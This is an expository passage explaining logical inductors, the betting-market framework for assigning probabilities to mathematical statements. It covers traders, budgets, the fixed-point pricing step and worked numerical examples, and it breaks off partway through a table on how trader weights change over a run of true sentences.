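# Logical induction's market of traders as a way to combine competing heuristics and values

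## What is a logical inductor, and what are its traders?

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a computer program will output, and revises them day by day as proofs come in. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the idea in September 2016. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary betting market, and the bettors, called traders, are programs. A trader can be very simple, reacting to one kind of error in the prices. Very roughly, a procedure is a logical inductor if no fast program can win unlimited money by betting at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

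The market combines many rules of thumb into one set of beliefs, even though each rule may cover only a small part of mathematics. This is why researchers have since asked whether something like it could also combine competing values.

### Logical uncertainty

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the example of the digit of pi in place 10^100. Most people, if pressed, would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one in ten. But the definition of pi determines the digit, which is uncertain only because nobody has the computing power to work it out. The one-in-ten estimate doesn't rest on a theorem either, because mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi.

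Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that follow from what we already know but that we haven't had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with the more familiar kind of uncertainty, using the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin, because thinking won't help. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, we can work out the answer just by thinking.

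Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1+1=2". A reasoner who obeys the laws must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that φ must have probability zero. Assigning φ a probability of 10% therefore breaks the laws whether φ is true or false.

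Yuan reaches the same point through coherence, which means that a set of probabilities agrees with logic and the laws of probability. Coherence requires equivalent statements to have equal probabilities. Given the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem gets probability 1 at once, even if its shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down. A coherent reasoner can still be unsure about statements that the axioms leave open, and can still learn a new axiom, but it cannot change its mind just by thinking longer, as mathematicians do all the time.

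Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. One proposed fix, which they associate with Ian Hacking and later Paul Christiano, is to apply the rule about A and B only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. That removes the contradiction but gives no guidance on the central question of which probability to assign before then.

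The value of the number can matter in practice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes programs that play a game of cooperation after reading each other's source code. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate too. It either finds the proof within its limits or doesn't, and it has no intermediate level of confidence. While still searching for a proof, an agent facing an unfamiliar program might well want a graded confidence in "the opponent cooperates".

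### The Dutch book argument, weakened

The best-known argument for obeying the laws of probability goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and it treats a probability as a price. Someone who thinks a statement is 30% likely should be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Now suppose she gives 51% to both a statement and its negation, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. A bookie sells her both bets for $1.02. Exactly one pays out, so she gets a dollar back and loses two cents. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. The argument rests on a theorem that any violation of the laws makes a Dutch book possible. Conversely, a person who obeys the laws is safe from Dutch books, given suitable limits on the bets. The encyclopedia's longer article of the same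 title credits this result to Lehman and Kemeny in 1955.

In the digit example, a reasoner buys and sells bets on φ at 10 cents. A bookie who knows the digit can buy the bet and collect a dollar if it is a 7, or sell the bet and keep the 10 cents if it isn't. Mathematics guarantees the reasoner's loss either way, so by this standard the 10% is irrational. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), an abridged version of the logical induction paper, credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that this standard asks too much. The bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so the reasoner would have to know all of them to be safe.

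The full-strength Dutch book argument leads to rather bad advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who has to post odds on a statement she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 might turn out right. Judged only by Dutch books, she should guess, even though her evidence may support nothing more definite than a price of one half.

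Hacking and Eells had both asked for a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, and logical induction supplies one. It keeps the bookie but changes what counts as beating the reasoner. The bookie needs a betting strategy that an efficient program can carry out, and whose winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. Winning 90 cents by happening to know one digit doesn't count. The reasoner may be ignorant of any number of facts, as long as no efficient program can exploit that ignorance in this way.

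Logical inductors came out of a narrower problem. According to MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), the institute's researchers wanted a reasoner under logical uncertainty to do two things. It should notice patterns in what is provable, for example that two claims about a program's output exclude each other, and it should notice statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi. Each was fairly easy to achieve alone, but the simple algorithms for one seemed incompatible with the simple algorithms for the other. Scott Garrabrant arrived at logical inductors while trying to achieve both, and wrote the paper with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor.

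One standard objection to Dutch book arguments is that a person can decline to bet, and another is that they may never meet a clever bookie. These objections seem less serious here because Garrabrant and colleagues do not rely much on the threat of losing money. The case for their criterion is mostly that many other desirable properties follow from it. They collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind and designed their method to have just two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookies. Ten more then followed as theorems. The remaining five did not, or not clearly, and some of the seventeen contradict one another.

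### Shares, prices and plausible worlds

The market trades shares in sentences of a formal language that can express statements about numbers and programs. A share is worth 1 dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market gives every sentence a price from 0 to 1 dollar, at which anyone may buy or sell shares. We read this price as the reasoner's probability for the sentence. For example, a price of 75 cents on day 12 means that the reasoner considers the sentence 75% likely that day.

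Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a huge spreadsheet, with one row for each sentence and a new column each day. They require explicit numbers in order to separate what the reasoner has already concluded from what it could conclude with more work. For example, almost everyone would agree that "1+1+1+1 is even", but most of us would have to stop and count if the sentence had some fifteen ones in it.

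The market receives proven sentences from an outside source called a deductive process, which slowly reveals more of them each day and never withdraws one. It is like a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. In the paper's standard example, the process has listed by day *n* every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

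The paper uses plausible worlds to value shares in sentences that have not yet been proven or disproven, so that a trader's performance can be judged before the proofs arrive. A plausible world on day *n* assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that is consistent with everything proven so far, by propositional logic alone. Propositional logic covers how "and", "or" and "not" connect sentences, but not the content of those sentences. A plausible world therefore cannot make both a sentence and its negation true, but early on it can make the same digit of pi both a 7 and a 3. Such a world stops being plausible when the deductive process lists a theorem that rules it out.

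### Traders and their orders

A trader is a program that each day outputs orders to buy and sell shares in sentences. The size of an order can depend on all the prices so far, including today's, but it must vary continuously with them, because otherwise stable prices might not exist. A trader may sell shares it does not own, and then owes a dollar per share in every world where the sentence is true. Its accounts also include the cash it pays or receives in each trade.

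The paper gives a day's orders for a trader with a grasp of basic arithmetic and some scepticism about Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes):

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | pays 3.60 dollars |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | receives 0.15 dollars |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share | receives 0.98 dollars |

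The trader pays 2.47 dollars on balance. Whether it has done well depends on which worlds are plausible. Suppose the deductive process has already listed "1+1=2" but nothing yet about Goldbach's conjecture. Then the four shares are worth 4 dollars in every plausible world, and the three sold shares cost nothing. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes a dollar on it and gains 53 cents overall. If it is false, the trader gains 1.53 dollars. Before the process lists "1+1=2", there are also plausible worlds in which 1+1≠2, and in the worst of them the trader loses 6.47 dollars.

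### What it takes to exploit the market

One good day proves little, so the definition looks at a trader's whole career. Add up everything that it has bought, sold and paid from day 1 to day *n*, value the total in each world that is plausible on day *n*, and collect these figures for all days together:

$$\{\, W(T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\}$$

Here each *T* stands for one day's trades, cash included, and *W*( ) is their net worth in dollars in the world *W*. The trader exploits the market if this set of numbers is bounded below but not above. This means its losses never exceed some fixed sum, say 100 dollars, on any day in any world plausible on that day. But for any sum, there is a day, and a world plausible on that day, in which its net worth exceeds that sum.

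A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion. "Efficiently computable" means that the number of steps the trader's program needs to produce its orders for day *n* can grow with *n*, but no faster than a polynomial such as *n* squared or *n* to the tenth. A program that needs 2 to the power *n* steps is excluded. Garrabrant and colleagues don't insist on this limit, and a stricter one would give what they call "dumber" inductors that run faster. Their main theorem is that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

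Two examples in "Logical Induction" show how the definition works. In the first, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the proof arrives on day 100 (the paper doesn't specify the day). By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50. A world in which 1+1=2 is false is still plausible, and in that world the trader's net worth is -$49.50, the lowest it ever gets. From day 100 on, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is $50 ahead on day 100 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. The market fails the criterion because the trader's gains grow without limit while its losses never exceed $49.50.

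If the market kept the price at 50 cents for a million days and then moved it to a dollar for good, this trader's profit would be large but finite, which does not count as exploitation. The criterion allows any mistake that the market eventually stops making, however long that takes.

For a second example, let φ and ψ be sentences such that arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. For instance, φ could be a sentence that the axioms leave undecided, and ψ its negation. The market prices φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for a total of 5 dollars. Once the deductive process has listed "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every remaining plausible world, so the twenty shares are worth at least 10 dollars. The trader is then ahead by at least 5 dollars, or by 15 in worlds where both sentences are true. If the prices stay the same and the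 trader keeps buying, it exploits the market.

No one ever learns the truth value of φ or ψ. The definition values shares by plausible worlds and requires no payout, so it can detect contradictory prices even when no proof will ever show which price was wrong. The paper also describes a market maker who pays out a dollar when a proof appears, but under that arrangement this trader would never be paid.

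A trader can exploit the market even if it gains in only some plausible worlds. Suppose the price of a sentence that can't be refuted falls towards zero. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, a second at 25 cents or less, a third at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, halving its limit each time. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but the number of shares it owns grows without limit. In the worlds where the sentence is true, its wealth does too, so it exploits the market even if the sentence is never proved.

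### How little a trader needs to know

The traders in these examples don't need to understand arithmetic. The one that bought φ and ψ used only the prices of the two sentences and the fact that at least one of them is true. Another of the paper's traders is even simpler. It compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation ("it is not the case that not φ"), then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in an amount equal to the gap between them. It doesn't use the meaning of φ, so it would work just as well on a meaningless string of symbols. If φ costs 40 cents and its double negation 50, the gap is a tenth of a dollar, so the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ, sells a tenth of a share of the double negation, and is one cent ahead in every plausible world. As the gap closes, its orders shrink to zero.

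A trader is best thought of as a heuristic for spotting one kind of mispricing. It doesn't need a complete picture of the world or an opinion on most sentences, and it may have no opinion even on the sentences it trades. Garrabrant and colleagues call this keeping the experts small, but the definition also allows much cleverer traders. In the discussion under Yuan's post, David Corfield, who has written on the philosophy of mathematics, objected that the most interesting source of a mathematician's confidence is a trained sense of analogy, and that the theory seemed to offer little on it. Benson-Tilsen replied that if mathematicians have some procedure for making accurate leaps by analogy, then presumably an efficient program could use it to trade, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematician. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that an efficient program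 could use the procedure, and nobody has written such a program.

The definition also includes traders with bad strategies. A program that buys "1+1=3" every day counts as a trader, but it does not exploit the market, because it loses money without limit.

A trader is a sequence of rules that turn prices into orders, and nothing in the definition gives it desires, even for profit. Its net worth is computed outside the trader to test whether the prices contain an error that those rules could keep exploiting. The double-negation trader has no stake in whether φ is true, and would place the same orders if φ were a theorem about primes or a claim that some program will crash.

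## How are prices set from the traders' orders?

Today's prices should leave the traders nothing to exploit, so they have to depend on the traders' orders, but those orders also depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity by having each trader submit a formula instead of a fixed order. The formula gives the number of shares the trader would buy or sell at any price, for example "2 × (0.8 − p) shares of φ, where p is today's price of φ". A program can then use all the formulas to search for prices at which the resulting orders earn almost nothing.

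The formulas may use past and present prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a kind of division that never divides by zero. Garrabrant and colleagues call the exact choice somewhat arbitrary. They need formulas that are continuous and quick to write down but can still pick out many kinds of mispricing.

The algorithm has three parts. The Budgeter limits what each trader can lose. The TradingFirm adds the limited traders together into one big trader. The MarketMaker finds prices at which this big trader gains almost nothing. The paper presents the MarketMaker first, but the algorithm is easier to follow in the sequence the orders take, which ends with the MarketMaker.

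The algorithm also needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No program can tell whether an arbitrary program always finishes in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial, which serves as a time limit. On day *n*, the algorithm runs an entry's program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid set of formulas by then, that entry places no orders that day. The list contains vast numbers of useless programs along with every efficient trader, and each efficient trader appears infinitely often because a longer time limit gives the same trader again.

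### Budgets

A budget is a whole number of dollars, *b*, that a trader may lose in any plausible world. Each day the Budgeter compares two amounts in every plausible world *W*. One is what the trader has left there, meaning *b* plus the net worth of its earlier trades in *W*. The other is what today's order would lose there. If the loss is larger than what is left in some world, the Budgeter shrinks the whole order by the fraction

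$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{\text{today's loss in } W}{\text{money left in } W}\right)}$$

Suppose a trader has a budget of 5 dollars, its earlier trades have lost 3 dollars in the worst plausible world, and today's order could lose another 4 there. It has 2 dollars left in that world, so the Budgeter halves the order. The Budgeter then sets every later order from this trader to zero, because the trader would have lost 7 dollars at full size, which is more than its budget. The Budgeter therefore shrinks a trader's orders on at most one day, and leaves all orders before that day at full size.

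Because today's loss depends on prices that have not been set yet, the fraction used to shrink the order is a formula in those prices. The formula uses only the permitted operations, so the shrunken order is still a continuous function of the prices. There are infinitely many plausible worlds, but by any given day a trader has traded only finitely many sentences. The Budgeter can therefore go through the true/false assignments to those sentences and discard the ones that the proven theorems rule out.

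Because the Budgeter uses the worst plausible world to calculate a trader's losses, an unsettled bet ties up budget. The trader in the earlier example buys one share of "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents, and the proof arrives on day 100. If its budget is 10 dollars, it has lost all of it by day 20 in the worlds where 1+1=2 is false, and the Budgeter cuts it off. On day 100 the proof eliminates those worlds. The trader's 20 shares are then worth 20 dollars, so it has doubled its money, but it never trades again. It would have needed a budget of at least 50 dollars to keep trading until the proof arrived.

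Some bets use no budget. The double-negation trader never has a net loss in any plausible world, so a budget of one dollar lasts it forever. The same is true of the trader that buys both φ and ψ, if it waits until the deductive process has listed "φ or ψ".

Suppose the price of a sentence keeps swinging between low and high. A trader could buy ten shares when the price is low and sell them when it is high, then do the same with a hundred shares, then with a thousand. It makes a profit on every round, but the amount at stake during a round grows without limit and eventually exceeds any budget, so by definition this trader doesn't exploit the market either. Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a trader that never holds more than one share. Another of their traders runs a long series of strategies side by side. It tracks which ones have "matured", meaning that they have now made a profit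 in every plausible world, and scales down each new strategy according to how much money the unfinished ones still have at stake.

The Budgeter is the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process, so the MarketMaker sets prices without checking what has been proved. Apart from what the traders compute for themselves, a proof affects prices only by changing which traders can still afford to trade. A trader that keeps selling a proven sentence for well under a dollar loses money in every plausible world and uses up its budget, while a trader that buys the sentence cannot lose money on the purchase.

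### Adding up the traders

The TradingFirm combines the first *n* traders on day *n*, so trader *k* joins on day *k*. Each trader appears in many copies, one for every budget of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on:

$$\text{TradingFirm}_n \;=\; \sum_{k \le n}\ \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\cdot \text{Budgeter}(\text{trader } k,\ \text{budget } b)$$

The firm multiplies every order of the copy by the copy's starting weight, 2^(-k-b). For trader 2, the one-dollar copy has weight 1/8, the two-dollar copy 1/16, and so on, for a total of 1/4. In general, the weights of trader *k*'s copies add up to 2^(-k), and the weights of all traders together add up to 1.

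The firm uses so many copies because the size of a good trader's losses can't be known in advance. The definition of exploitation guarantees only that they are bounded. With a copy at every budget, at least one has a budget large enough to cover them. The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but the program can still compute it. The first *n* traders can have lost only a limited amount by day *n*, so all copies of a trader with budgets above that limit place the same unshrunken orders, and the program can combine them into a single term.

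The firm needs budgets because, without them, one trader's losses can hide another's gains. Suppose trader 2 sells one share of "1+1=2" every day and trader 3 buys one, both regardless of the price. With weights of 1/4 and 1/8, the firm would be a net seller every day. The MarketMaker could then price the sentence at zero forever, since nobody gains by selling for nothing. Trader 3 would get a free share every day and exploit the market as soon as the proof came in. In the firm's total, trader 2's weighted losses would be twice as large as this gain. With budgets, trader 2's copies stop trading one after another as they go one dollar, two dollars, three dollars into debt, and trader 3's purchases begin to affect the price.

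Budgets also limit the firm's losses. A copy with budget *b* can lose at most *b* dollars, which the firm multiplies by 2^(-k-b). These scaled limits add up to 2 dollars over all traders and budgets, so the firm is never more than 2 dollars down in any plausible world.

This scheme strongly favours traders that risk little money before their bets are settled. Half of a trader's weight is in its one-dollar copy and a quarter is in its two-dollar copy. The trader that needs 50 dollars to wait for the proof of "1+1=2" would therefore reach day 100 with only one part in 2^49 (about 563 trillion) of its starting weight. A trader that acted on the same mispricing by buying a single share for 50 cents and waiting would keep all of its weight.

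The weights also depend on the order of the list, which is arbitrary. Trader 40 starts with about a trillionth of the total weight, but it would start with a quarter if it were second on the list. The proof that no efficient trader exploits the prices works for any order, but a different order can produce quite different prices, especially early on. No later step adjusts the weights, so a successful trader doesn't gain weight, although its past winnings let it place larger orders before the Budgeter intervenes.

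### Finding the prices

The MarketMaker takes the firm's combined formula and looks for prices at which the firm cannot gain. This is easy for a single sentence, by an argument known before logical induction. *Defensive forecasting* describes a game in which Skeptic announces a continuous betting strategy, Forecaster replies with a probability, and Reality determines the outcome. Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic's capital from growing. If Skeptic's strategy places no bet at some probability, Forecaster announces that probability. Otherwise, the strategy must buy at every probability or sell at every probability, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. Forecaster then announces 1 if the strategy always buys and 0 if it always sells.

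The firm's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others, so the MarketMaker has to set all the prices together. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the earlier theorem to many quantities at once. In that paper's game, Reality announces an outcome at the end of every round, and the bets pay out. In logical induction, an outcome may take a million days or never come, so the MarketMaker has to find prices at which the firm can't gain whichever sentences turn out to be true.

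Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such prices exist by means of a map that turns one set of prices into another. Let *V* be a set of prices, and let *T*(*V*)[φ] be the number of shares of φ that the firm would order at those prices, negative if it sells. The map is

$$\text{fix}(V)(\varphi) \;=\; \max\bigl(0,\ \min\bigl(1,\ V(\varphi) + T(V)[\varphi]\bigr)\bigr)$$

The map adds the size of the order to the price and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, and "Logical Induction" acknowledges that this is odd. The map is useful because the prices it leaves unchanged are exactly the ones the MarketMaker needs. It isn't meant to describe how prices move.

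Each day the firm's orders mention only finitely many sentences. With two sentences, a set of prices is a point in a square, and with three it is a point in a cube. In general the cube has one dimension for each sentence in the day's orders, as IssaRice works out in *Logical inductor construction*, a reader's notes on the proof. The map sends every point of this cube to a point in the same cube, and it is continuous because the orders are. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous map from such a cube to itself sends at least one point to itself.

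At that point the firm's order for each sentence has to be one of three kinds. If the firm buys φ, the map adds a positive number to the price, and the price can only stay the same if it is already 1. If the firm sells φ, the price must already be 0. Otherwise the firm doesn't trade φ. A share bought for a dollar is never worth more than a dollar, and a share sold for nothing can only cost the seller money. So in every world *W* the firm's gain is

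$$\sum_{\varphi}\ \bigl(W(\varphi) - V(\varphi)\bigr)\cdot T(V)[\varphi] \;\le\; 0$$

The proof requires prices to be bounded. If a price could rise forever, a trader that always ordered one more share would push it up by one at every step, and the map would have no fixed point. Prices of sentences already lie between 0 and 1, but *Market Logic I*, which sketches a similar market for goods of any kind, has to stipulate these bounds for every good.

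Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it. The MarketMaker therefore uses a slightly weaker condition, that the firm gains at most 2^(-n) dollars in any world on day *n*. The firm's gain changes continuously with the prices, so all prices close enough to the fixed point meet this condition, and some of them are ordinary fractions. The program goes through all finite lists of sentences with fractional prices until it finds one that passes. Each check takes a finite number of steps, so the search always ends, although it can take extremely long.

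As a side effect of this procedure, any sentence that the firm doesn't trade on a given day gets a price of zero. In its early days the algorithm therefore assigns probability zero to almost all mathematical sentences, true or false, because no trader on the list has yet placed an order on them.

The MarketMaker can do this against any trader, including one that takes far longer than polynomial time. But this alone doesn't make the prices informative about mathematics. If a trader buys every sentence it mentions, the MarketMaker can set all of those prices to 1, whether or not the sentences are true. The prices become informative because the firm contains every efficient trader, so prices that keep one of them from profiting leave others a way to profit.

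### Why the orders must be continuous

Suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. It trades at every price, so the MarketMaker cannot set a price at which the trader stops. Suppose also that the sentence is χ, "my price today is below 50 cents", which logicians can construct using a standard method for self-reference. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, and the trader has paid less than 50 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for at least 50 cents.

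This trader is right whatever the market does. If it bets on a new sentence of this kind each time its last bet has settled, it never risks more than a dollar and gains at least 50 cents on each bet. If the definition allowed such traders, no computable sequence of prices could satisfy the logical induction criterion.

A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. It might buy one share at 45 cents or below, sell one share at 55 cents or above, and in between order 20 × (0.5 − p) shares, where p is the price in dollars and a negative order is a sale. At exactly 50 cents it orders nothing. Every continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another orders nothing at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the continuity requirement to reading the prices with finite precision.

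Traders usually lose little by this. For example, one trader in the paper profits when a price swings from below 40 cents to above 60. It starts buying just under 45 cents, increases its order proportionally as the price falls, and places its full order at 40 or below, rather than following the obvious rule of buying only when the price drops below 40. It sells in the same gradual way between 55 and 60 cents, and still profits on every swing.

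The market also prices self-referential sentences. With an example threshold of 80 cents, the sentence for each day *n* is "my price on day *n* is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each day's sentence on that day converges to 80 cents as the days go on. If the price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days, those days' sentences would all be true, and a trader could buy them and gain at least 25 cents on each. If the price were 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, those sentences would all be false, and a trader could make money by selling them. The same argument works for any fixed gap, however small, so the gap has to shrink to zero.

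The price can be slightly below 80 cents on some days, which makes the sentence true, and at or above 80 cents on others, which makes it false. In the long run, no efficient trader can predict the outcome well enough to profit. The fraction of these sentences that have been true so far keeps coming back as close to 80% as we like. The paper compares this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true gives you a reason to doubt it, and becoming confident that it is false gives you a reason to believe it, so your confidence should end up hovering around 80%.

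The theorem applies to the long run of such a sequence, so the price of any one sentence might still be far from the threshold on an early day. *Logical Induction* conjectures that continuity is a general way for limited reasoners to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. It also mentions a few alternatives, such as letting traders submit a range of trades they would accept at each price, or hiding the prices and showing traders only random true-or-false answers drawn according to the market's probabilities.

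### One day, worked by hand

In this example with made-up numbers, only two of the first three traders place an order on day 3, both on the same sentence φ, whose price is *p*. Trader 2 orders 2(0.8 − *p*) shares and trader 3 orders 2(0.3 − *p*). Trader 2 buys if φ costs less than 80 cents and sells if it costs more, so loosely speaking, it values φ at 80 cents. Trader 3 likewise values φ at 30 cents. Neither has traded before, and neither can lose more than 32 cents at any price, so even the one-dollar budgets don't limit their orders. The copies of trader 2 therefore have a combined weight of 1/4, and those of trader 3 have a combined weight of 1/8.

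The firm's order is the weighted sum of the two, and the MarketMaker looks for the price at which it is zero:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2(0.8-p) + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 2(0.3-p) = 0$$

$$p = \frac{\tfrac14\cdot 0.8 + \tfrac18\cdot 0.3}{\tfrac14+\tfrac18} = \frac{0.2375}{0.375} \approx 0.633$$

The price is an average of 80 cents and 30 cents in which trader 2 counts twice as much as trader 3. At this price the two traders take opposite sides of the same bet:

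| | Order | Weight | Weighted order | Result if φ is true | Result if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 2 | buys 0.333 shares | 1/4 | buys 0.083 shares | gains 3.1 cents | loses 5.3 cents |
| Trader 3 | sells 0.667 shares | 1/8 | sells 0.083 shares | loses 3.1 cents | gains 5.3 cents |

The last two columns are in weighted money, meaning the amounts after the firm has scaled the orders down. In either case, one trader gains what the other loses, so the firm as a whole gains nothing. The day's trading still changes how much each trader has left to lose, and over many days this shifts the price towards whichever trader does better.

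A trader's influence on the price is its weight multiplied by how steeply its orders respond to the price. If trader 3 orders 8(0.3 − *p*) shares instead, reacting four times as strongly to the same gap, the price falls to 46.7 cents, even though its valuation and weight haven't changed.

Budgets keep traders from gaining unlimited influence this way. If trader 3 orders 80(0.3 − *p*) shares, the price drops to about 33 cents. At that price, its full order would lose about $1.53 if φ is true, which is more than the copy with a one-dollar budget can afford. The Budgeter shrinks that copy's order for the day and then permanently stops it from trading, and trader 3 loses half of its weight.

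These prices are all exact solutions, but the MarketMaker only needs an approximate one. On day 3 it accepts any price at which the firm can gain at most 1/8 of a dollar. In the original example, every price from about 37 to 83 cents is acceptable. A search that tries simple fractions first would stop at 50 cents, where the firm buys a tenth of a share and can gain at most 5 cents. Early prices therefore depend heavily on the order in which the program tries fractions. If the same two orders were the only ones on day 10, the price would have to be between about 63.0 and 63.5 cents.

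### Why no efficient trader exploits these prices

Each day the algorithm gives the past prices to the TradingFirm, passes the firm's formula to the MarketMaker, and publishes the prices the MarketMaker returns. The proof that these prices form a logical inductor uses two facts about the firm.

In every world, the MarketMaker lets the firm gain at most 1/2 of a dollar on day 1, 1/4 on day 2, 1/8 on day 3, and so on. The firm's total gain therefore stays below a dollar however long the market runs, which means the firm doesn't exploit the market.

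Now suppose some efficient trader exploits the market. This trader is on the list, say at number *k*. The firm ignores its orders from before day *k*, but leaving out these finitely many orders changes its net worth by only a limited amount, so the remaining orders still exploit the market. Since the trader's losses are limited, there is some budget *b* that it never uses up. The Budgeter does not change the orders of the copy with that budget, so this copy exploits the market too.

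The firm contains the copy with weight 2^(-k-b). All the other copies together can never be more than 2 dollars down in a plausible world. So on every day, and in every world plausible on that day,

$$\text{net worth of the firm}\ \ge\ 2^{-k-b}\cdot(\text{net worth of the copy}) - 2$$

If an efficient trader could exploit the market, its copy's net worth would have no upper limit. Even if the copy's weight in the firm is tiny, it is fixed, so the firm's net worth would have no upper limit either. But we have just seen that the firm's net worth never exceeds a dollar. So no efficient trader can exploit the market, and the same inequality limits how much any single copy can earn.

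The argument covers only the traders on the list. The firm itself isn't one of them, because it has to run more and more programs with longer and longer time limits, so no single polynomial bounds its running time. The proof also doesn't rule out exploitation by a trader that takes longer than polynomial time, such as one that computes the digits of pi far ahead of the market and bets on them.

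## How does a pattern that a trader has spotted end up in the prices?

In a logical inductor, the MarketMaker takes each day's orders into account before it sets the prices, so a trader that has spotted a sound pattern can move the price before it has earned anything. The trader does not need unlimited profits to do this, and no efficient trader with limited losses ever makes them.

Garrabrant and colleagues use an ever-richer trader in their arguments, but only to derive a contradiction. If an efficient program could pick out a pattern in what is true and the prices never came to reflect it, an efficient trader could use the pattern to exploit the market. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern. This argument covers every logical inductor, whatever method produces its prices, but it doesn't show how the pattern gets into the prices.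 We can trace that in detail for the paper's own algorithm, starting with how much money a trader can make.

### The most a trader can win

Two facts from the existence proof set a limit. The TradingFirm as a whole is never more than a dollar ahead, and all the copies except any one we single out are never more than 2 weighted dollars down. The weighted winnings of the remaining copy therefore can't exceed 3 dollars. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has weight 2^(-k-b), so

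$$\text{net worth of the copy} \;\le\; \frac{1+2}{2^{-k-b}} \;=\; 3\cdot 2^{k+b}$$

Those 3 dollars are all the money there is to win. Up to 2 dollars come from the budgets of copies that lose, and up to 1 dollar comes from the small daily gains that the MarketMaker allows. A copy with weight 1/8, such as trader 2's one-dollar copy, can therefore win at most 24 dollars before weighting.

The ceiling is very high for traders late in the list. Trader 20's one-dollar copy could win up to 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about 6.3 million. If it gained 5 cents a day from some mispricing, it would take about 126 million days to reach that ceiling. Each additional dollar of budget doubles the ceiling.

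The ceiling applies to the copies inside the firm, so a trader that keeps raising its stakes beyond any budget may still show ever larger profits on paper. The formula is specific to this algorithm. For other logical inductors, the criterion guarantees that every efficient trader with limited losses has a ceiling, but doesn't specify how high it is. *Market Logic I* sets a much lower ceiling by limiting all the money in its economy to one dollar.

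### A run of true sentences

No winner takes over the market, as the two traders from the worked example show. Trader 2 orders 2(0.8 − *p*) shares and trader 3 orders 2(0.3 − *p*), where *p* is the price. Their starting weights of 1/4 and 1/8 give a price of 63.3 cents. Suppose they place the same kind of order on a new sentence every day, and nobody else trades these sentences. Every sentence is true, and the deductive process lists each one before the next day's trading. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the MarketMaker finds the exact price each day.

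On the first day trader 3 sells two thirds of a share at 63.3 cents and loses 24.4 cents when the proof arrives. After four days it has lost 97.8 cents, so its one-dollar copy has 2.2 cents left. On day 5 the Budgeter shrinks that copy's order to about a tenth of its full size, and from day 6 it sets the order to zero. Half of trader 3's weight was in that copy. With only 1/16 left, the price becomes

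$$p = \frac{\tfrac14\cdot 0.8 + \tfrac1{16}\cdot 0.3}{\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}} = 0.700$$

The two-dollar copy drops out next, then the three-dollar copy:

| Days | Weight trader 3 has left | Price | Trader 2's winnings by the last of these days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1/8 | 63.3 cents | 49 cents |
| 6–8 | 1/16 | 70.0 cents | 73 cents |
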